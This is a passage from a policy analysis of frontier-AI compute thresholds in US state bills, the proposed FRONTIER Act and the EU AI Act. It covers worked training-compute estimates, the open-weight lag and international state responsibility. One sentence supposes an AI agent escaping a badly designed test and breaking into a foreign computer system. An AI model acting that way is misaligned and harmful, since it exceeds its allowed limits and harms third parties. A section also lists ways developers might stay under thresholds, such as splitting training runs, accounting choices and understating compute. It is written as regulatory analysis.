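The June discussion draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no expiry date. Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In its June framework, Anthropic had said that Congress should preempt state laws only if it creates a rigorous federal regime, and then only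 narrowly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly argues that a federal law that falls short of minimum conditions should not preempt any state law on frontier AI.

### Where the bills stand

According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are preparing a third proposal in the Senate, a draft bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The article gives no compute, revenue or spending threshold, so it is unknown how the bill would treat small developers.

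Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, when it was out of session for the midterm elections, and Amodei was still calling for one at the end of November. Of the three proposals, only the FRONTIER Act is known to have been introduced. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

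## The same developers under each law

A developer that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws, and would have none under the FRONTIER Act. Revenue and spending matter only above that threshold. The EU's threshold for its strictest tier is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue or spending, so it covers some developers that the American laws do not.

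### What is known about each developer

xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the best-documented leading laboratory. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 operations in the data of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute. Epoch AI puts that model at 4.6 × 10^26, and Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

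Estimates for its rivals are much weaker. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but calls the figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the US threshold. It has no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models date from 2025, and their successors are probably well above the threshold.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is an example of a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. It has said it will not sell a product until it has built a safe superintelligence. Its training compute and spending are unknown.

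The open-weight developers are Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The non-profit is Ai2, a research institute in Seattle. Its OLMo 2 32B, from March 2025, has 32 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 1.2 × 10^24 training operations. The last case is a hypothetical company that fine-tunes Mistral's newest model with 10^22 operations. An eight-chip server could do the fine-tuning in a little over two weeks.

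| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue and spending |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | About 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | Revenue in the billions with SpaceX; AI spending probably above $10 billion over three years |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Little or no revenue (presumed); spending unknown |
| Mistral | Around 10^25 (estimate, worked out below) | Revenue probably above $50 million over three years; spending unknown |
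| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Probably near or above 10^25 (estimate) | Unknown |
| Ai2 | About 1.2 × 10^24 (calculated; later models may differ) | Gifts and grants; far below the leading laboratories |
| Fine-tuning company | 10^22 of its own (invented) | Makes no difference |

On these figures, the laws would treat them as follows:

| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
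|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Full duties in all three; yearly outside audits only in Illinois, from 2028 | All systemic-risk duties | Top tier, with a government-licensed verifier |
| Safe Superintelligence, if above 10^26 | Light duties and no fines in all three | Probably none while the model is only for research; all systemic-risk duties if it is meant for release | Lowest tier until revenue passes $50 million over three years |
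| Mistral | None | All ordinary duties; probably systemic-risk duties too | None |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | None, on present estimates | Systemic-risk duties likely for Moonshot, uncertain for DeepSeek | None, on present estimates |
| Ai2 | None | At most a copyright policy and a summary of training content | None |
| Fine-tuning company | None | None for so small a change | None |

xAI's position shows how the affiliate rules work. The state laws add SpaceX's income from rockets and satellite internet to xAI's own. The FRONTIER Act's faulty definition of an affiliate would leave that income out if SpaceX owns xAI directly. If xAI's own revenue over three years is $5 billion or less, the error would move one of the world's largest AI developers down a tier.

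### Mistral Large 4, worked in full

Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026. It is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion were active on each token, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Each training token therefore took about 6 × 49 × 10^9, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations. The number of tokens needed to reach each line is:

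10^25 ÷ (2.94 × 10^11) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

10^26 ÷ (2.94 × 10^11) ≈ 340 trillion tokens

Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters for the finished model, which lowers the two figures to about 32 trillion and 320 trillion.

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. Two years later, a run of 34 trillion tokens would be large but plausible, while 340 trillion would be 23 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Mistral Large 4's actual token count is unknown, and Mistral usually discloses little about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scored the company zero on its question about public datasets because Mistral had disclosed nothing about how it acquired them.

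The hardware gives a second estimate. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch in two months on about 4,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If Mistral achieved 35% of that speed, a reasonable guess for a large run, the total would be:

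4,000 chips × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That estimate is probably too high. If all of that compute had gone into the initial training run, the model would have been trained on about 62 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Mistral's team told Journal du Net that the model's quality came mainly from reinforcement learning, for which they generated hundreds of thousands of practice environments. Chips usually run less efficiently during reinforcement learning because they spend much of their time generating text. If they ran at 19% of peak speed, the total would fall to the EU threshold.

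Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives a slightly lower count of 3,800 chips and reports three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the final release. The Commission would include that training in the total. The total is most likely somewhat above 10^25, but an outsider can't be sure.

It is much easier to judge whether Mistral crossed the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and it probably did not. Over 81 days, 4,000 chips at full speed could have performed only 7 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, Mistral would have needed to sustain about 71% of peak speed to reach 10^26, and large training runs rarely come close to that.

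In the EU, Mistral therefore has all the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider. Its licence lets companies modify the model and use it commercially, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. This kind of restriction probably disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption under the Commission's guidelines. The exemption would not apply above 10^25 operations anyway.

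If the total did pass 10^25, Mistral also had to notify the Commission. According to news.at, the company's documents do not show how the model is classified. Mistral could argue that the model is not among the most advanced because it used far less compute than the leading models. But the company concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier, which would weaken that argument whatever safeguards it has added.

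In the United States, Mistral has no obligations for the same model, although Microsoft already offers it on its cloud platform. If the model had passed 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act would have required a transparency report for the October 6 preview. It would have required another when Mistral published the parameters on October 29, provided the change called for a new risk assessment, because the U.S. House of Representatives text gives the release of a model's parameters as an example of a substantial modification.

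Mistral may not stay below the threshold for long. The 4,000 chips drew about 10 megawatts, and the company wants a full gigawatt, which it would split between customers and research. A twentieth of that would power some 20,000 similar chips, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 66 days. Mistral is already raising the money. It closed a €3 billion funding round in September, heise's *Mistral AI* reports an $830 million loan for a data centre near Paris, and IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* mentions a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. Only spending on development would count towards the FRONTIER Act's spending test, but that could well exceed $1 billion over three years. Mistral would then move directly from no federal duties to those of a large frontier developer.

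### The Chinese models

The same calculation works for the Chinese open-weight models whose sizes appear in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*:

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
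| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 400 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 1,040 trillion |

Kimi K3 is the most likely to be over the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 was, would have taken 9.2 × 10^24 operations before any reinforcement learning, and most developers now use more data than that. DeepSeek V4 Pro is in much the same position as Mistral Large 4. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is almost certainly below the threshold, unless its developer used a lot of compute on reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

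Moonshot would need ten times as much data to bring Kimi K3 to the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, told Journal du Net that most Chinese laboratories have two to three times as many chips as Mistral used, which suggests 8,000 to 12,000. If those chips were as fast as Mistral's, which US export controls make doubtful, a developer with 12,000 could reach the threshold in about 110 days by using them all to train one model. Lample said the largest competitors have several hundred thousand chips or more. At the same speed, 200,000 chips would reach the threshold in less than a week.

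### Which line lets each developer out

The revenue test decides the outcome only for Safe Superintelligence, and only if the company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it may not exempt any developer today. xAI's Grok-3 is the only model above that threshold whose compute Epoch estimates with high precision, and xAI has plenty of revenue. But Epoch projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, and some of these will surely come from companies with modest sales.

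If Safe Superintelligence did train such a model and kept it in-house, California would probably learn of it only from an incident report. The public might still not learn of it, because the state's Office of Emergency Services anonymises and aggregates the information in its yearly summary of these reports, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes.

Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are exempt from the American laws only because their training runs are too small, so removing the revenue test would change nothing for them. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic's framework proposes, would cover at least some of their models, but the framework would apply to the companies only if they also met its revenue or spending test. The decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26 operations of cumulative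 training compute.

Ai2 comes closest to having no duties under any of the laws, even without an academic exemption. New York's exemption would not cover it, because Ai2 is neither a college nor in New York. In the EU, its OLMo model is above the 10^23 guide figure for general-purpose models, but its free licence removes most of the duties. If the release does not count as a commercial activity, Ai2 may have no EU duties.

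The fine-tuning company is also exempt, although it may have trouble finding out how much compute it can add. If Mistral Large 4 took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the company could add 5 × 10^24 before becoming a provider in the EU. If it cannot estimate the original figure, the Commission's fallback limit is either 3.3 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^22, depending on how Mistral's model is classified. Eight chips would reach the lower limit in about eight weeks. The company could avoid relying on the fallback by estimating the original figure from the chip count Mistral gave to journalists, using the hardware method above.

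### Ways to stay below a line

A company could try to avoid these laws by dividing a model's training between two subsidiaries. If each spent 9 × 10^25 operations, the finished model would have taken 1.8 × 10^26, and handing the model over would cost almost nothing. SB 53, the other state laws and the FRONTIER Act combine affiliates only for the money tests, though a court could still treat the two subsidiaries as one developer. EU law deals with this better, because a company that has a model developed for it and releases it under its own name is the provider of the whole model.

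None of these laws adds up the compute of separate models. A developer could train ten specialised models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and build a product that sends every question to the most suitable one. The developer would have used 6 × 10^26 operations in total without training a frontier model. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model do count together because they are parts of one model. The statutes don't define how closely separately trained models must be joined to count as one. Keeping the models separate probably reduces capability somewhat, so this approach would appeal mainly to companies that prefer specialised models anyway.

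Starting from someone else's model helps a developer less than it might seem. Suppose an American company trains Mistral Large 4 further, using 9.9 × 10^25 operations. The company's own compute stays below California's threshold, while the finished model's total is about 1.14 × 10^26. Mistral's contribution adds only about 15% to what the company used itself. To exceed the threshold by much more, the company would need a base model trained with close to 10^26 operations, and few developers have one to license. In the EU, the company would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model after adding about 5 × 10^24 operations.

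Deliberately holding back revenue to stay under a threshold makes little business sense, because a company would give up hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid writing a safety framework and the risk of state fines of at most $3 million per violation. Accounting choices are a more realistic way to stay under it. The definitions in SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, do not explain how to calculate gross revenue. If a cloud company sells $700 million of access to a laboratory's model and keeps 30%, the laboratory might report $700 million or $490 million, depending on which company counts as the seller. Only the higher figure is above California's threshold. The FRONTIER Act doesn't explain the calculation either, but with its $50 million floor and three-year window, far fewer companies would benefit from reporting the lower figure.

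A laboratory could also keep its rich backers from becoming affiliates. Ball's draft federal statute is stricter than SB 53 and treats as an affiliate anyone who holds 25% of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the board or otherwise has a controlling influence. Even that definition would exclude most investors. Samsung led Mistral's September round, which raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. If Samsung had provided all the money, it would have bought about a seventh of the company, so its revenue would not count as Mistral's unless it had other shares or special rights.

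A company can delay reaching Ball's spending threshold more easily than the FRONTIER Act's, which ignores accounting treatment. Ball's test counts expenditures as US accounting rules recognise them, which arguably lets a company spread the cost of its chips over several years.

The simplest way to stay under a threshold may be to understate the compute. California's transparency report does not have to give a figure, and a developer below the threshold files nothing. Epoch's estimates of compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested them on models whose compute it knew. A model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations could easily be estimated at 7 × 10^25. The Commission can demand a provider's records to check, but SB 53 gives the California Department of Technology no such power for its yearly review of the definitions.

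## How soon developers below the lines reach frontier capability

Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot have no duties under the American laws because their training runs are probably too small. The leading open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind the best models on most measures, and the compute needed to match any given model falls severalfold each year. A rival state could therefore have reason to care about models of this size, which it would have little reason to do if they were years behind.

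### The lag behind the leading models

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers offer only through their own services. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one number. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

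The definition of "significantly better" favours open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testing may exaggerate the gap if the hosting services that testers use run the open models badly. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method, so a new calculation could give a different lag.

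Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking skills, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two ways:

- On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.
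- On simulated networks, each model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not even among the best at hacking.

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's result on the simulated network suggests that some good open-weight models are further behind. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also says that its results cannot be extended to other capabilities and do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

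The lag also depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in the evaluator Arena's ranking of text models. But UK AISI's joint study with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the model significantly below the newest frontier models. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimates that the overall lag is at least four months and most likely six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

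### What the lag means for developers below a line

Some open-weight models are large, and so are some of their developers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models. A developer the laws don't cover may keep its models closed, as Safe Superintelligence might.

The lag is still a useful guide to what developers can do below 10^26 operations, because several leading open-weight models were trained with far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. If the estimate covers only the initial training run, reinforcement learning that added about 3% would take the model over the threshold.

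The lag is a poor guide to what an ordinary startup can train, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have far more compute than a startup does. But a startup can download their models. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

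### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better training methods and better data both raise it, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

A tenfold fall therefore takes 1 ÷ log10(r) years. At three times a year, log10(3) is 0.477, so a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. Published estimates of the rate vary widely:

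| Yearly factor | What the estimate rests on | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Small training experiments, extrapolated upwards | 2.9 years |
| 3 | Models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Benchmark scores and training compute, to 2025 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | An expert's best guess for all training | 1 year |
| 16 to 60 | The models that reached each capability with the least compute, 2023 to 2025 | 7 to 10 months |

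The factor of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty. Then they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in the same family share training methods and data and differ mainly in compute. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, better methods added 0.297 a year at constant compute. The yearly saving is therefore:

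e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Anson Ho, who led that study, has since raised his best guess to 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The higher figure includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training run. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly.

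*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, gives the highest estimates. For each level of capability, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before. The median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 per year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement gives 60. This method is the most relevant to developers the laws don't cover, because it measures how little compute others need to match a capability that already exists. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

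*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to think small developers may reach frontier capability more slowly. It attributes most past efficiency gains to a few changes that help more at larger scales. Switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. In experiments that Ho describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation.

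The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, citing research from 2024. Factors of 3 to 10 are a reasonable middle range, at which the tenfold fall takes one to two years. Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. With both effects, even at the slow rate of 3, a capability that costs $35 million in chip rental today would cost about $2.3 million in two years.

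### Why training compute tracks capability less well

The gap between compute and capability is already visible in the figures that Epoch AI publishes. Higher index scores mean more capable models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (estimate) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
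| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Grok 4 was trained with five times the compute of the American threshold. Within seven months, Kimi K2.5 matched its score with less than an eightieth of the compute, which puts it below even the EU threshold. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score, well inside the margin of error, with about an eleventh of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall more than a hundredfold a year, far faster than Ho's best guess. General progress in algorithms is unlikely to explain all of that drop. Distillation, tuning to benchmarks and errors in the compute estimates probably account for much of the rest.

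GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

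If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, the model would not count as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, although it was the state of the art at release. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total. Further gains would then again require more training compute.

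Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing thresholds ignore this compute. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold: using a lot of compute at the answering stage, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models and expanding a model. But a developer pays for the extra compute every time it uses the model, so a small company could demonstrate a dangerous capability this way more easily than use it on a large scale. Barnett adds that if dangerous results required a great deal of compute, only large clusters might be able to produce them.

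### How far distillation can take a follower

Through distillation, a developer benefits from training that someone else has paid for, because it trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens of such data can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a model of 32 billion parameters on that much data takes:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

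That is less than a hundredth of the EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model, though the developer also needs a base model to start from. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the results depended on size:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
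| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation can enormously reduce the compute needed to do well on a single benchmark. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI thinks it probably reduces the compute needed severalfold, but by less than tenfold. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for that model's weak results on hacking. A trailing developer that wants its model to reason well in many settings will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

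Leading companies can make distillation harder by withholding their best models or offering them only to selected customers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained up to 100 billion tokens.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute. If everyone needs a third as much compute for the same result, a company with ten times as much compute as its rivals keeps that advantage. Epoch AI argues that the largest companies may gain even more, since they can run more experiments, and that they produced many of the main advances, including reasoning models. Other developers can copy an advance, but they need time to work out the method and perhaps three months for a new training run.

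A rough calculation shows how these forces could produce the lag that Epoch AI and AISI measured. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the leaders' effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows fifteenfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute that grows at the same pace would then be about ten months behind. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by two-thirds, the lag falls to about five months.

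On these assumptions, the follower neither catches up nor falls further behind. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years because export controls limit China's supply of chips. The gap might widen if the leaders' own models speed up their research.

A stable lag offers little reassurance about a particular dangerous capability, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after the leading developers have built more capable ones. The lag does allow time to prepare, and AISI regards the months before open-weight models catch up as an opportunity to strengthen computer defences.

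### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are poor proxies for risk. That same year, Heim and Koessler defended them as a first filter. Later work has added support for both positions.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists several weaknesses of compute thresholds. Models that work with different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, and training compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that the EU threshold is fixed while frontier training compute doubles about every six months. As budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. As efficiency improves, it also misses more models that are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

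Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is an indirect measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favors compute because regulators can count it objectively and act early, and would use capability tests to adjust the threshold over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that the burden on industry is low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Even *Beyond Training*, despite its criticism, would keep training thresholds as a pre-screen.

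Using compute to decide which models to examine first therefore has broad support. The evidence on how soon other developers catch up counts much more strongly against a law that imposes no requirements below its threshold and gives no agency the power to examine models there. Barnett argues that a training threshold protects against dangerous models only if those models need large, monitored clusters and everything below the threshold remains safe. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions, so he expects that governments relying on a threshold would have to lower it, and would probably also need to restrict some research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months.

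### How long a fixed line stays meaningful

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will keep covering the largest developers as long as they keep increasing their training runs, but it will limit what uncovered developers can build for a much shorter time. Middle estimates are that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. At those rates, a capability that first appears at the threshold can be reached with a tenth of the compute within one to two years. The full range of estimates is about seven months to a little over three years, and Kimi K2.5 suggests that a well-equipped follower can be even faster.

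Lowering the threshold to keep pace with efficiency gains would soon bring in developers very different from those covered now. If efficiency improves threefold a year, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations by 2030 to keep covering every model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026. The non-profit Ai2 used roughly that much compute for OLMo 2 32B. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 7.7 × 10^22, which is below the level at which the EU normally treats a model as general-purpose.

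## Whether exemptions weaken what a state can promise a rival

How much an exemption for small developers weakens a state's promise to a rival depends on the wording of the promise. The exemption barely weakens a promise about named companies, but it contradicts a promise that nobody in the country will do a certain thing. Debate over the thresholds has mostly concerned their domestic drawbacks and benefits. Their effect on promises between states must largely be inferred from the laws and from general international law.

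### Three kinds of promise

Suppose the United States wanted to reassure China about dangerous AI models. It could word the promise in at least three ways:

| Promise | Example | What breaks it | Effect of exempting small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named companies | Six listed companies will have outside auditors check their safeguards | One of the six fails to do so | Almost none |
| Due care | The government will take reasonable steps to stop developers from causing serious harm abroad | The government neglects a danger that it knew about | Some, if ignoring small developers was unreasonable |
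| Whole territory | Nobody in the United States will train a model with a certain capability | Anyone does it, even a developer the government has never heard of | Contradicts the promise, unless another law binds the exempt developers |

Whether another law covers exempt developers depends on what the promise forbids. If it forbids breaking into foreign computers, criminal law already applies to companies of every size. But US computer-crime law generally requires intent, and an AI agent that escapes from a badly designed test may break into a foreign system without anyone intending it. If the promise forbids training a certain kind of model, no federal statute currently enforces it against large or small developers.

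Exemptions for startups don't weaken promises that concern only what governments do themselves. For example, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

### What a state is responsible for

If an American startup harms a rival state, that state cannot usually treat the startup's conduct as that of the United States. The basic rules are in the United Nations' 2001 articles, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty. Bodansky and Crook point out in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles* that the UN General Assembly commended them to governments and left open whether to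 adopt them.

Private conduct counts as the state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. According to the commentary by the International Law Commission (2007), the UN body that drafted the articles on state responsibility, direction or control qualifies only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation and the conduct was an integral part of it.

One of the commentary's main examples is Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the contras, a rebel force. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did, despite "heavy subsidies". The commission also treats a state-owned company's conduct as separate from the state's unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its control to achieve a particular result.

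By analogy, a government grant or shareholding would not make an AI laboratory's work the government's own, but a government instruction to train a particular model probably would.

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. If a crowd storms an embassy, the host state is responsible for failing to protect the building, but not for the crowd's actions. According to a United Nations record of the commission's debates, officials' failure to protect others likewise does not turn a private act into an act of the state.

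Lawyers call the standard of effort due diligence. An example is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The court added that control of territory does not in itself prove knowledge, but that an injured state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because it cannot investigate there itself.

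No international court has applied this duty to an AI developer, so it is uncertain how one would judge an exemption. A government could argue that exempting small developers was reasonable because they added little risk. That defence weakens once officials have reason to doubt it, and a rival's lawyers would surely cite SB 53's finding that smaller companies' models may become dangerous. The government could not excuse itself by replying that its own law exempted the startup, because domestic law does not excuse a breach of an international obligation.

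If a state makes a promise about its whole territory, regulating carefully might not be a defence. Article 14 of the United Nations draft provides that a state breaches a duty to prevent a given event when the event occurs. Lawyers usually read such duties as requiring reasonable effort, so this rule would matter most if the state worded its promise as a guarantee, because a single startup could then put it in breach.

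### Who can make the promise

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, and they generally need the consent of Congress for any other binding agreement with a foreign power. California has signed memoranda with Chinese ministries on climate policy, but the memoranda were not legally binding.

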